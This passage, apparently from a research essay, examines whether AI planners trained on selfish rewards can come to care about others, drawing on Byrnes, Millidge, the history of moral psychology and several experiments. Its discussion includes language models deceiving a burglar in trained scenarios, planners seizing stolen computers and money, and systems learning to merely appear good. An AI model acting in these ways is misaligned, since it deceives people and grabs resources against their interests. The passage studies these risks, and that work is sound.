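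Suppose a person's value for the thought "my friend is suffering far away" starts at −1. If the thought brings no reward, the update rule moves the value towards 0, as it would for an unrewarded habit, and the concern disappears. If the predictor makes the thought itself bring a reward of −0.5, the value settles near −0.5 and the concern persists.

#### Sympathy reward

In Byrnes's proposed mechanism for sympathy, a predictor recognises that the person is thinking about another human and activates a signal in the steering part. A circuit there combines this signal with how the other human seems to feel. An innate setting, which marks the other as friend or enemy, determines whether their pleasure feels good or bad, and bodily arousal determines how strongly. The resulting reward attaches value to whatever the person was thinking just before, such as the idea of bringing a sick friend some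 soup. In the helping example, the circuit makes w positive for a friend, close to zero for someone who seems unimportant and negative for an enemy.

This reward depends on how others seem to be doing, so a person can also raise it without helping anyone. The simplest way is to look away from a suffering friend and think about something else. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is fine. These are human forms of specification gaming, and Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever resist them than that they use them. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention on the sufferer, that other social drives such as love play a part, and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), he compares the choice between helping and looking away to coming across litter in a park. A visitor may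 pick up one piece, but will probably walk away from a dumpster's worth. Very strong distress at another's pain may likewise make people turn away instead of helping.

Sympathy reward can also favour overriding what people want. Byrnes says it would give people some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy friend's drink. He thinks most people don't want to do this because the other main social reward usually outweighs that motive.

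#### Approval reward

That other reward responds to what people think of us. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) illustrates it with a person called Zoe. When Zoe is paying attention to me, I feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The circuit is the same as for sympathy, but here the other person is thinking about me. So I come to want Zoe to like me and what I do. The predictor then extends the reward to times when Zoe is absent and I only imagine her reaction.

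Imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may imagine it as often as 10,000 times a day, and he equates the resulting feeling with pride. By his account, someone saving for a car gives up money now but also feels proud straight away, because they imagine telling their friends about the plan.

He contrasts this with a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want the programmer to notice it following the rules, but not to take pride in following them, because the reward depends on what the programmer sees. Approval reward depends instead on what the person receiving it is thinking. Someone who breaks a rule unseen still knows they broke it, and the thought of a friend finding out brings a negative reward.

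If Byrnes is right, helping when nobody will ever find out is not a clear test of caring, because people can still be rewarded by imagining approval. Alice might comfort her daughter out of sympathy, out of pride in being a loving mother, or both. A case where these motives conflict would be more informative, such as someone secretly helping an outcast whom all their friends despise.

#### How well supported the mechanism is

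Byrnes presents much of this as hypothesis. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Commenters have also pointed to behaviour that the account doesn't easily explain. One asked under *Social drives 1* why people feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier if seeing someone as an enemy makes their suffering feel good. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. That might answer the question, but it also makes the account harder to test.

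Another commenter argued that approval reward cannot explain how people first came to punish those who break harmless norms, such as rules of dress. Punishing someone wins approval only if others already see it as a sign of support for the norm. Byrnes replied that punishment could start for other reasons. If one sister wants sushi and the other wants pizza, they may get angry because each is making the other's evening worse. Once people have learned that others get angry at what they oppose, a person can show support for a norm by getting angry at whoever breaks it.

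### Does the argument assume that the planner wants reward?

A planner that wants fruit is different from one that wants the reward it receives for fruit. Byrnes expects something closer to the second, but his argument about behaviorist rewards doesn't depend on this. A planner that sincerely wants to write a good scientific paper could still use stolen computers and money to write a better one. He needs to assume only that the planner has some goal that more resources would serve, and that the goal doesn't include other people's welfare.

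The second condition depends on how closely training makes the planner's values match its reward, and AI safety researchers disagree about this. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself, that reward merely shapes patterns of thought that depend on context, and that an AI may end up with almost any long-term goal. Each relies on the fact that an AI with the predicted motive would behave in ways that training rewards.

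In the helping example, a planner that values the other agent's welfare and one that wants the returned favour both help whenever p is high. Training that contains only such cases favours neither motive. The two planners behave differently when p is below 0.22, where the caring planner still helps and loses up to 0.1 in reward each time. The pressure against caring therefore depends on how often training includes cases where helping lowers reward.

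Byrnes himself gives an example in which people's values conflict with their reward function. Many people avoid addictive drugs that their brain's reward function would rate highly, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values. A planner that somehow came to care about others might likewise alter its reward function to reward caring.

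But caring would be harder to protect than a dislike of drugs. Someone who never takes a drug never receives the reward that would change their mind. A planner that acts on its concern for others gives something up each time it helps, and each unrewarded act lowers the value it gives to helping. So Byrnes can accept that values may differ from rewards and still expect unrewarded concern to disappear in a planner that keeps learning. His reasoning is much weaker for a system that stops learning, or for one that can change its own reward function before the concern fades.

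A commenter under the 2026 post argued that planners maximise an internal evaluation, which could in principle respond to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter added that a long search might find plans that score highly on the planner's internal measure of loyalty without being loyal. A planner that works in the real world must already avoid plans that exploit errors in its own world model, so the methods that make it competent might also protect such values, though nobody has shown that they would.

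### Is "search or imitation" exhaustive?

Several readers asked Byrnes how he knew that only search and imitation could produce impressive feats. He added conventional programming to the list but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He said that any other promising approach would have attracted many researchers, and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the field today, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has tried.

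Readers proposed candidates such as a system that reasons at length, keeps its best and most decent work, and trains on that, or many language models that programmers connect with ordinary code. One reader noted that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor a search for a goal.

Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of AI systems are sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they develop new sciences as humans did. They would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would build up until the process failed. To prevent this, they would need some standard of success, and training towards that standard would gradually remove any kindness they began with.

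In this reply, Byrnes defends a narrower claim than his original one. Many impressive feats don't require thousands of years of discovery without human input, so the sealed box example allows for very capable systems that are not ruthless. One reader also proposed training for good character throughout, so that the system would keep being rewarded for kindness. Byrnes's argument that goals wear away doesn't directly rule this out, though he would expect a reward for good character to teach the system to appear good.

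Even a complete list would describe only where a system's competence comes from. A planner can search well for ways to help people if its values favour helping. Byrnes's own example is humans, who he thinks built civilisation through the planning and reinforcement learning in their brains. Human restraint supports his view only if it comes from social drives in the reward function.

### What "Reward is Enough" claims

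In their 2021 paper "Reward is Enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. Social intelligence is an ability to understand and deal with others, which does not amount to concern for them. The planner in the helping example also needs this ability to estimate p. The thesis could therefore be entirely true of planners that care about nobody, although it appears to oppose the view that a planner values only what it is rewarded for.

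In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) criticised the paper for failing to distinguish between an animal's learning from rewards during its lifetime and evolution, which shapes the species over many generations as if reproductive success were a reward. Byrnes thinks the thesis is trivial if it refers to evolution, which obviously did produce perception and language. He thinks it is wrong if it refers to learning within a lifetime, because brains use several training signals.

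His example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward the better the song sounds. The part that decides how to spend the day should find practice more rewarding the worse the song sounds, because a bad singer needs more practice. One shared reward can't train both parts, and the bird's brain uses separate signals. In such a brain, the "reward" in "what the reward pays for" has to mean the signal that trains the choice of actions, since other signals train other parts.

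The distinction matters even more for motives than for skills. Reproductive success includes no term for the welfare of strangers, yet evolution produced people who sometimes care about strangers. If evolution counts as the learner, a process whose reward did not encode caring has already produced caring. Byrnes argues that evolution did this by building social drives into each brain's reward function.

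One commenter under the 2026 post thought evolution favoured people who really cared about their friends, because those who only pretended to care would eventually give themselves away and lose their friends. The commenter thought AI developers could select for trustworthy AI in the same way, and developers can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect one another.

Byrnes disagrees because a sufficiently clever pretender can copy anything a sincere friend does. He thinks pretending takes little mental effort, as people show whenever they switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. In his view, evolution produced sincere concern because it could not build a direct desire for many grandchildren into the brain, and because humans are not good enough at long-term planning to pursue such a desire ruthlessly. He expects neither limit to apply to a superintelligent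 planner. He also points out that programmers normally write an AI's reward function, so no process like evolution would add social drives to it unless somebody set one up.

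## The view that concern for others spills over from learned values

Millidge thinks an AI might come to value other people's welfare even if programmers never give it a social drive. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that an entirely selfish reward function can lead to some concern for others, as a side effect of how a brain estimates rewards it has never received. Millidge calls the argument speculative. He accepts that evolution has shaped human empathy, but thinks evolution worked on something that was already there.

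### From one's own pain to another's

A world model represents each situation with a code, such as MuZero's hidden state. An animal experiences only a tiny fraction of the situations its code can represent, so its learned reward model has to estimate the reward for the rest. Millidge treats this as ordinary supervised learning from past codes and the rewards that followed them.

The world model also compresses what it learns. A more compact model has a single concept of pain and adds whose pain it is, so the codes for "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" have much in common. Keeping my pain and your pain completely separate would require two versions of every concept, one for me and one for everyone else, which Millidge thinks would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. He thinks this overlap also explains mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action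 and when it watches another animal perform it.

If the reward model gives similar predictions for similar codes, the value learned for one code spills over to others like it. From experience, the learner predicts a negative reward for "I am in pain", so it also predicts a somewhat negative reward for "you are in pain", even though your pain has never lowered its reward. A planner that scores imagined futures with this reward model will rank plans that hurt you a little lower. In the orchard, a tall agent that had learned to value eating fruit would also place some value on the short agent eating it.

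Millidge suggests that the brain makes this error in two systems. One predicts reward and guides choices, and the error there makes people want to help. The other, centred on the amygdala, predicts bodily reactions such as flinching, and the error there makes people wince when they see someone hurt.

### Which learners should show it, and towards whom

If spillover depends on similar codes, a learner should empathise more with others the more similar its representations of them are to its representation of itself. Millidge says this holds for humans, who empathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with closely related species than with distant ones. Since all mammals' brains learn a world model and a reward model, he expects nearly all mammals to show some empathy. He also expects psychopaths to have wider problems learning from reward and punishment.

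His prediction about more capable learners is less definite, because the theory is compatible with either more or less spillover. A larger world model may contain better general concepts, which would increase spillover, but a larger reward model may also draw finer distinctions, which would reduce it.

Millidge exempts AIXI, the idealised maximiser, because it can look up the true utility of any situation it simulates. It has no learned reward model, so it can't make the error. The exemption is narrow, because even a chess program that can identify exactly which final positions are wins relies on learned estimates when its search stops earlier, and those estimates could generalise wrongly.

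Millidge sees reason for hope about AI because a system that learns mostly from human text and works in human environments may represent human experiences well, and perhaps as similar to its own. He also sees reason for doubt, because a program that runs across a data centre has no body like ours, so little in its own experience may resemble pain or hunger. He suggests that developers could give an AI test situations during training to measure whom it empathises with, and could edit its internal representations to bring people closer to the situations it already values.

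A commenter on Millidge's post doubted that the useful part of a value would be what spilled over. If I model how much you like chocolate and your liking spills over into my own values, I may want chocolate for myself. If there is only one bar, this would lead to conflict rather than kindness. Millidge's argument works only if I come to value the event "you eat chocolate", and a compressed world model doesn't guarantee that.

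### Tofu and feta

Byrnes thinks the argument fails because brains easily learn different feelings about similar things. His example in *Against empathy-by-default* is tofu and feta, which look alike and are both foods people can pick up with a fork. But liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, because the two taste different and the adult has formed a separate opinion of each.

Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. Both events involve tofu, but only the first requires Byrnes to chew and fills his stomach. His world model has to separate the two events to predict what will happen next. Once it represents them differently, the reward model can learn to value them differently. If the reward model predicts a reward when Ahmed eats and none arrives, the prediction error lowers its estimate for next time.

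One commenter suggested another way empathy could arise: the easiest way to predict a person is to imagine being that person, which uses the same brain machinery as one's own feelings and so produces similar feelings. Byrnes answered that brains also keep track of why something is good or bad. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy it with feta, but someone who picks up tofu only for its taste has no reason to want feta just because the fork feels similar. Likewise, a person who dislikes being punched because it hurts has no reason on that basis to dislike a punch that lands on someone else, since it doesn't hurt them.

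Another commenter described making a sudden comeback in a strategy game. He imagines his opponent's dismay vividly and accurately, but imagining it makes him feel the opposite, and he chuckles.

Byrnes concedes that spillover can happen briefly. A child who loves tofu may feel well disposed towards feta until the first bite, and a baby who likes hugs may for a moment enjoy seeing someone else get one. He doubts that the effect on motivation would last even five minutes. He also accepts that the overlap in concepts is permanent, since some of the same neurons represent tofu whoever is eating it. He thinks evolved social drives may use that overlap, but that the overlap produces no concern by itself.

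The comparison with food works best where feedback is strong and frequent. A mouthful of feta immediately corrects a wrong expectation about its taste. When a learner expects reward from someone else's happiness, the only feedback is that no reward comes, and how much the learner changes in response depends on how it learns.

### A small model of how long spillover lasts

Suppose a code has just two entries. The first is 1 whenever a pleasant event occurs. The second is 0 if the event happens to the learner and 1 if it happens to someone else. The reward model gives each entry a weight, so it predicts a reward of w1 for the learner's own event and w1 + w2 for another's. The learner has had 100 pleasant events of its own, each with a reward of 1, and has watched n pleasant events happen to others, each with a reward of 0. It chooses the weights that minimise

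100(w1 − 1)² + n(w1 + w2)² + 10(w1² + w2²)

The first two terms are the squared prediction errors. The last penalises large weights, a common technique called regularisation. It favours leaving w2 near 0, which means treating the two kinds of event alike until the data justify a distinction. In the comments under Millidge's post, Byrnes mentioned that regularisation might preserve empathy, but he didn't know how that would work.

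Setting the derivatives to zero gives:

w1 = 100 / (110 + 10n/(n + 10))

w1 + w2 = w1 · 10 / (10 + n)

| Events of others observed (n) | Value of own event | Value of another's event | Other's value as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1% |

A learner values another's pleasure as much as its own if it has never watched anyone else. After five observations, it values the other's pleasure about two thirds as much as its own, and after a hundred, less than a tenth as much. With no penalty, a single observation would reduce that value to 0.

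The share in the last column is 10/(10 + n), regardless of how many pleasant events the learner has had itself. Suppose the learner can repeatedly give up one pleasant event to provide two for someone else. It will do so while the share is above one half, that is, while n is below 10. If it starts at n = 5 and updates its reward model after each act, it will help three times and then stop, because each act adds two more unrewarded events to its data.

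Spillover lasts longer under some conditions. The simplest is that the learner rarely sees how others fare, which keeps n small. Social animals don't meet this condition because they see how others fare constantly.

The penalty may also grow with the data. If it were 0.1 per event instead of a fixed 10, a learner with equal numbers of its own and others' events would value another's event at one sixth of its own. That ratio would stay the same however much data it collected, so the learner would always keep some concern for others. Whether brains learn this way is an open question. An engineer who wanted accurate predictions would probably reduce the penalty.

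Another possibility is that the code hardly distinguishes self from other. If the second entry were only 0.1 for someone else's event, then after a hundred observations the learner would predict a reward of 0.45 for the other's event and 0.50 for its own. But its own events always bring 1, so it would be wrong about its own rewards. A world model that separated the two more clearly would predict much better, and Byrnes thinks the model has to separate them anyway for the learner to know when to chew.

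The brain might also send no error signal when another person's pleasure brings no reward, in which case n would in effect stay at 0 however much the learner saw. Alternatively, some circuit might provide a real reward at those moments. If each of the hundred events involving others brought a reward of 0.5, the learner would value such events at about 0.53. Both possibilities require something besides a reward model that learns from selfish rewards.

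### Millidge's reply

Byrnes first raised the problem under Millidge's original post. If a learner predicts a reward when it sees someone else eat chocolate, that prediction is soon corrected because the learner gets no chocolate. Millidge agreed that this kind of correction happens a lot. He thinks people generally lose empathy with age and experience, and stop reacting to things they have seen many times.

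To explain the empathy that remains, Millidge suggested that the brain passes the prediction error to another region, which determines whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. That region then returns an actual reward, positive or negative, so both a friend's happiness and an enemy's misfortune feel good. On this account, spillover supplies a raw signal from which evolution and learning build more complicated social emotions. Byrnes had proposed a similar mechanism in the same discussion, which detects when a thought is a simulation of someone else's feelings and can then withhold the error signal.

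This reply brings the two views close together. If a brain region produces real reward when a friend is happy, the reward function is no longer selfish, and the region serves the same function as Byrnes's sympathy circuit. They still disagree about how much evolution had to add. Millidge thinks the signal appears by default and evolution adjusts it, while Byrnes thinks the evolved mechanism accounts for nearly all of the concern. Byrnes also asked how the region would distinguish a friend from an enemy, which Millidge's suggestion doesn't explain.

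The difference matters for AI, which has no evolved friend detector. One commenter predicted that an AI without such evolved nudges would not develop human-like empathy. Millidge agreed that the AI's reward function and training data would determine what social behaviour, if any, it developed. He also accepted that strong optimisation would probably remove the spillover. He suggests that developers could use spillover as a starting point and strengthen it through training, but he does not claim it guarantees that an AI will care about people.

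Wincing is a harder case for Byrnes. He says that he still cringes a bit when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach, although such punches have never hurt him. His explanation is that tensing the stomach for no reason does almost no harm, and he would accept 50 false alarms to be ready for one real blow, so the brain should learn very little from each false alarm. If each one counted for a fiftieth of an ordinary observation in the small model, a hundred of them would still leave 83% of the spillover in place. He also guesses that the brain uses some 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide whether to cringe, so it can make much finer distinctions when judging value. If he is right, people can go on wincing at another's pain long after spillover has stopped giving them any reason to prevent it.

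### Machines that apply their own values to others

Several experiments have built learners that judge another agent's situation by their own experience. The earliest is Empathic DQN, which Bussmann and colleagues developed in 2019 to reduce accidental harm. DQN is a standard method in which a neural network, Q, learns the value of each action. Their agent has a second network, which chooses its actions and trains towards this target:

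target = β · (value of the agent's own situation) + (1 − β) · (value of the other's situation)

The program estimates the other agent's value by building an imaginary scene in which the two agents have swapped places and applying Q to that scene as if it were real. The weight β measures selfishness. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and near 0 it pursues only its estimate of the other's reward.

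In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed. A harmed cat disappeared, so the robot could remove the only danger by harming it. Over five runs of each version, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly, but eventually learned to survive without harming it.

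In the other test, a robot and a human shared nine batteries, and each battery was worth 0.1 less to its owner than the one before. They split the batteries most equally at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

These agents extend values from self to other, as in Millidge's argument, but they do so because the designers wrote the program that swaps the two agents and chose β. Q also trains only on the robot's own rewards. It never learns that a safe cat brings the robot nothing, so the correction Byrnes describes can't happen.

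Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the hand-written swap. Each of their agents trains a reward model on its own experience, then applies it to what it sees happen to others. The designers use the running total of these predictions to compute a social term, which they add either to the agent's reward or to the rule that updates its policy. One version of the term rewards the agent when others do well on average, and another penalises inequality.

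The agents played three games in which selfish learners usually fail to cooperate. In the first, some agents must give up some reward to pull a lever so that others can leave a room. In the second, agents must clean a river so that apples keep growing, and in the third, they must leave enough apples to regrow. In every game, the best of the new agents earned more in total than agents without a social term. They also did better on Nash welfare, a measure that is high only if every agent does reasonably well. In the lever and river games, they matched agents that could see the others' true rewards.

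The result supports one part of Millidge's argument. A reward model trained only on its owner's experience can estimate how good outcomes are for others well enough to guide cooperation, at least where the same events are good for everyone. The result doesn't support the claim that concern appears by default, because those estimates affect behaviour only through the social term. Mohamed and colleagues also train the reward model only on each agent's own events, which keeps n at 0 in the terms of the small model.

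### Training self and other to overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. In their main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one, which both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with the cheap one.

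The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in who was planning the theft. In one prompt the model had to suggest a room to itself, and in the other to Bob. An added loss measured how much the activity in one layer of the network differed between the two prompts, and training reduced that difference. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model and tested every result on 250 new versions of the scenario.

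| Model | Deceptive answers before | After a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

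The effect carried over to only some new situations. In a treasure-hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving entirely, while Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. In an escape-room scenario, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. All three models still usually answered correctly when asked where Bob believed an object was, so they had not simply stopped distinguishing themselves from him.

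These results concern deception and are little evidence of whether the model cares about Bob. When the model picks a room for itself, it has good reason to pick the one with the expensive object. If training makes it handle Bob's question in the same way, it will also name that room to Bob, whether or not it cares if Bob gets what he wants.

Carauleanu and colleagues also ran an experiment with reinforcement learners. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed it. The blue agent earned reward for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. After 10,000 episodes with an added overlap loss, during which it still earned this reward, the blue agent behaved more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. The experiment doesn't show whether the change would have lasted if the overlap loss had been removed while deception was still rewarded.

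High overlap in this experiment may reflect indifference as easily as empathy. The measure compares the blue agent's network activity when the red agent is out of sight with its activity when the red agent appears nearby, so an agent that ignored the red agent would have perfect overlap. Honest agents did have more overlap than deceptive ones, and with enough episodes this distinguished the two every time. But an honest agent that goes straight to the goal has little need to notice who is following.

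*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for being driven mainly by intuition, and notes that the method depends on correctly finding a model's representations of self and other.

Millidge also predicted that networks would develop mirror neurons if they learned among other agents. Wyrick's master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), looked for them in small networks trained on a game about a frog and a toad. Some units came to respond both to an agent's own distress, which the game represented as loss of energy, and to the other agent's. This happened when the networks were a suitable size and the game linked the two agents' fortunes. Wyrick argues that a network that is too large can memorise each situation separately, so it doesn't need to share units between self and other. The result supports Millidge's claim about shared codes but doesn't test whether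 value spreads through them. Wyrick designed the game to promote cooperation and trained the networks with supervised learning instead of reward.

### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated knowing about another's need from having a stake in it. Their agents try to keep an internal energy level near a set point, and they earn reward when their distance from that point, called the drive, falls. In the simplest task, one agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner, which can't feed itself.

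They compared four versions of the agent with food. The first knew only its own energy level, and the second could also observe its partner's. The third could not observe the partner's level, but its drive depended on it:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth version could observe its partner's energy level and also had this coupled drive. Only the two versions with the coupled drive learned to share food. The one that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The one that could observe it learned to pass food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

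Episodes ended if either agent went too long without food, but this gave a selfish agent no incentive to keep its partner alive. Its reward was the change in its own drive. Apart from discounting, those changes add up to the difference between its drive at the start and at the end, so a longer episode earned it nothing extra.

In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. The agent could not read its partner's energy directly, but both agents displayed "expressions", lists of five numbers that the same fixed network produced from their energy levels. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expressions. Each version had 20 runs, and the score was the average number of steps that both agents survived.

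| What the agent had | Average survival with a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's state as an observation only | 342 to 356 steps | 295 to 368 steps |
| Coupled drive only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625 to 2,812 steps | 1,125 to 1,182 steps |

The ranges cover two ways of showing the agent its partner's state, as a raw expression or as an inferred energy level. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its estimates were meaningless at first. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and they leave the reason to further study.

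Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a small planner whose rules he wrote by hand, so that he could trace every decision. The planner scores plans only by its own predicted internal state. A number λ determines how much of its partner's distress counts as its own. In the food-sharing task, the planner eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner when λ is higher. Helping leaves the planner with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

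When Sanyal switched off the coupling, or fed it a false signal about the partner's energy, the planner stopped helping. In a longer task with a corridor, it helped at every coupling strength he tried from 0.25 upwards when energy use was low, but never when energy use was medium or high.

Sanyal argues that this is more than a renamed social reward, because the partner's welfare never appears as a separate term in the planner's score. This distinction accurately describes the program, but it makes little difference to whether caring has to be built in. The partner's distress still raises the number the planner is designed to keep low, because Sanyal set λ above 0.

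| Experiment | How the agent judges the other's situation | What makes the judgement affect its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Its own value function, with places swapped | A selfishness weight below 1 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Its own reward model, applied to what happens to others | A social term in the reward or the update rule |
| Yoshida and Man | Direct access, or a decoder trained on its own expressions | A coupling weight of 0.5 |
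| Sanyal | Direct access | A coupling weight λ |

The designers supplied everything in the right-hand column. Carauleanu and colleagues likewise added the loss that made self and other overlap.

Yoshida and Man's agents without coupling come closest to showing what happens by default. They had learned values and could see their partner's need, which some saw as an energy level inferred in the same way as their own, but they did not learn to help. This counts against the idea that concern appears whenever a selfish learner can perceive another's state. It is a weak test of Millidge's version, though, because the partner's state reached the network through separate inputs, and the agents had no self-supervised world model that would save space by using one concept for their own state and their partner's.

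A fairer test would give a planner a selfish reward, a world model trained to predict both agents, and a learned reward model, with no social term in any of them. The experimenter would record how much reward the planner predicts for its partner's meals as it watches more of them. If Byrnes is right, that prediction should fall towards zero. If it levelled off well above zero and led the planner to keep giving up food, Millidge's mechanism would have produced concern that the reward function does not encode.

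## The view that cooperation which pays becomes valued for itself

Spillover starts from an error in the learner's predictions, but a learner might also come to care about others without any such error. Helping others often brings reward, so a learner may help for the reward and, after years of this, come to value helping for its own sake. Barnett's internalisation is a recent version of this idea, but philosophers held it long before anyone built a reinforcement learner.

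### Virtue, money and the sailor who misses the sea

The English physician David Hartley published *Observations on Man* in 1749. According to the scholarly website Romantic Circles, he held that people acquire their moral sense through the association of ideas rather than being born with it. A thing that regularly accompanies pleasure comes to please by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartley also thought that ambition, as a person's main pursuit, creates problems it can't solve, which push the person towards self-interest, and that the failures of self-interest may then push them towards sympathy. Someone who reaches sympathy also revises their idea of their own interest.

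John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), compared virtue with money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it buys fade. He thought people come to value virtue in the same way. They first behave well because it brings pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain, and through association some come to love virtue for its own sake.

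Mill described two changes that are easy to confuse. Virtue can become a source of pleasure, so that a person enjoys acting well and feels bad about failing to. In a reinforcement learner, this would change what the learner finds rewarding. A person can also act well for so long that they continue out of habit, even after the pleasure has gone. Mill recommended the habit because he thought pleasure and pain were too unreliable to keep anyone's conduct steady.

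G. E. Moore, in a chapter called *Hedonism*, accused Mill of contradicting himself. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, but he also admitted that people desire money and virtue for themselves. He explained this by saying that money becomes part of a miser's happiness. Even if that doesn't save his ethics, his psychological claim that people can come to desire such things for themselves could still be true. If a learner's reward has come to include another's welfare, the learner values that welfare for itself, even if it also feels pleasure when the other does well.

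Loving virtue is different from loving people, and this difference matters more to the question of caring. Someone can want to be generous without caring about whoever receives the gift. This may have been partly true of Crumpler and Grossman's participants, who donated even though their donations did not benefit the charity.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) extended the idea to adult motives in general. He was arguing against psychologists who traced every motive to a few inborn instincts. He thought that a motive grows out of earlier ones and then stops depending on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards lose him money.

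In one of Allport's examples, a young mother doesn't want her child and looks after it only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. Through caring for the child, she comes to love it. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her money and will never support her, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she still stands by him. She passes the persistence test because her care continues after all her original reasons have gone.

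But the mother may have had an inborn drive that only needed time with the child to take effect. Byrnes points out in the comments under *Against empathy-by-default* that mice have particular hormones and groups of cells in the hypothalamus that make them care for their young, and he sees no reason why humans should lack something similar. Habit explains most of Allport's experimental evidence without requiring a new motive. For example, rats that learned a task while hungry often performed it when full. Rats whose ears an experimenter had irritated were still cleaning them unusually often a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation.

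The psychologist William McDougall asked why, if means can turn into ends, a perfected skill such as walking doesn't become an ever stronger motive. Allport replied that only unfinished things drive people. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, while an adult walks to get somewhere. People stay interested in art, science, religion and love for life because they never complete them. This might explain why concern for others lasts, but an activity can be endless without being valued for itself, as housework is for most people.

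This dispute mattered to philosophers because it bears on psychological egoism, the view that all human motives are ultimately self-interested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* classes this view as an empirical claim about which motives people have, not which they ought to have. Michael Slote's *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964) argued that learning theory might support it. Clark Hull, B. F. Skinner and other learning theorists held that all higher motives develop through reinforcement from a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and never become independent of them. If they were right, a person's kindness lasts only as long as it keeps some link with food, comfort or sex. Allport accepted that children start out selfish, but he thought this link later breaks and kindness can continue without it.

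### From useful rules to moral principles

Barnett starts by arguing that in a society that punishes theft, people have to earn money by doing something others will pay for, so self-interest leads them to help. He thinks prosperous societies broadly work this way in peacetime, and that even a psychopath would usually gain nothing by hurting people. But if nobody ever penalised shoplifting, self-interest would conflict with the public good.

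Barnett argues that as people learn they don't benefit from hurting others, they come to see it as wrong and not merely disadvantageous. He thinks this is why people don't betray each other as soon as circumstances change. In his view, different circumstances would produce different principles, given enough time. For example, he expects that most people would eventually believe killing animals for food was wrong if it became illegal and taboo.

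Gunnar Zarncke, who proposed the highly social species described earlier, makes the more modest claim in the same discussion that people are kind because they correctly predict that others will respond well, and that this prediction holds in almost every environment. Someone from a religious town who moves to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins friends, but being nice still does. He adds that psychopaths often learned antisocial behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness brought them nothing, and that many behave well in stable surroundings with strong social feedback.

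Zarncke's claim could explain much kind behaviour. It doesn't explain kindness in the cases the persistence test is meant to find, because someone who is kind because of a prediction will stop when the prediction changes. Zarncke doesn't rely on this claim alone, and thinks human empathy may combine social instincts with the indirect rewards of being kind. Barnett's claim is more ambitious, since a moral principle is supposed to outlast the circumstances that made it useful.

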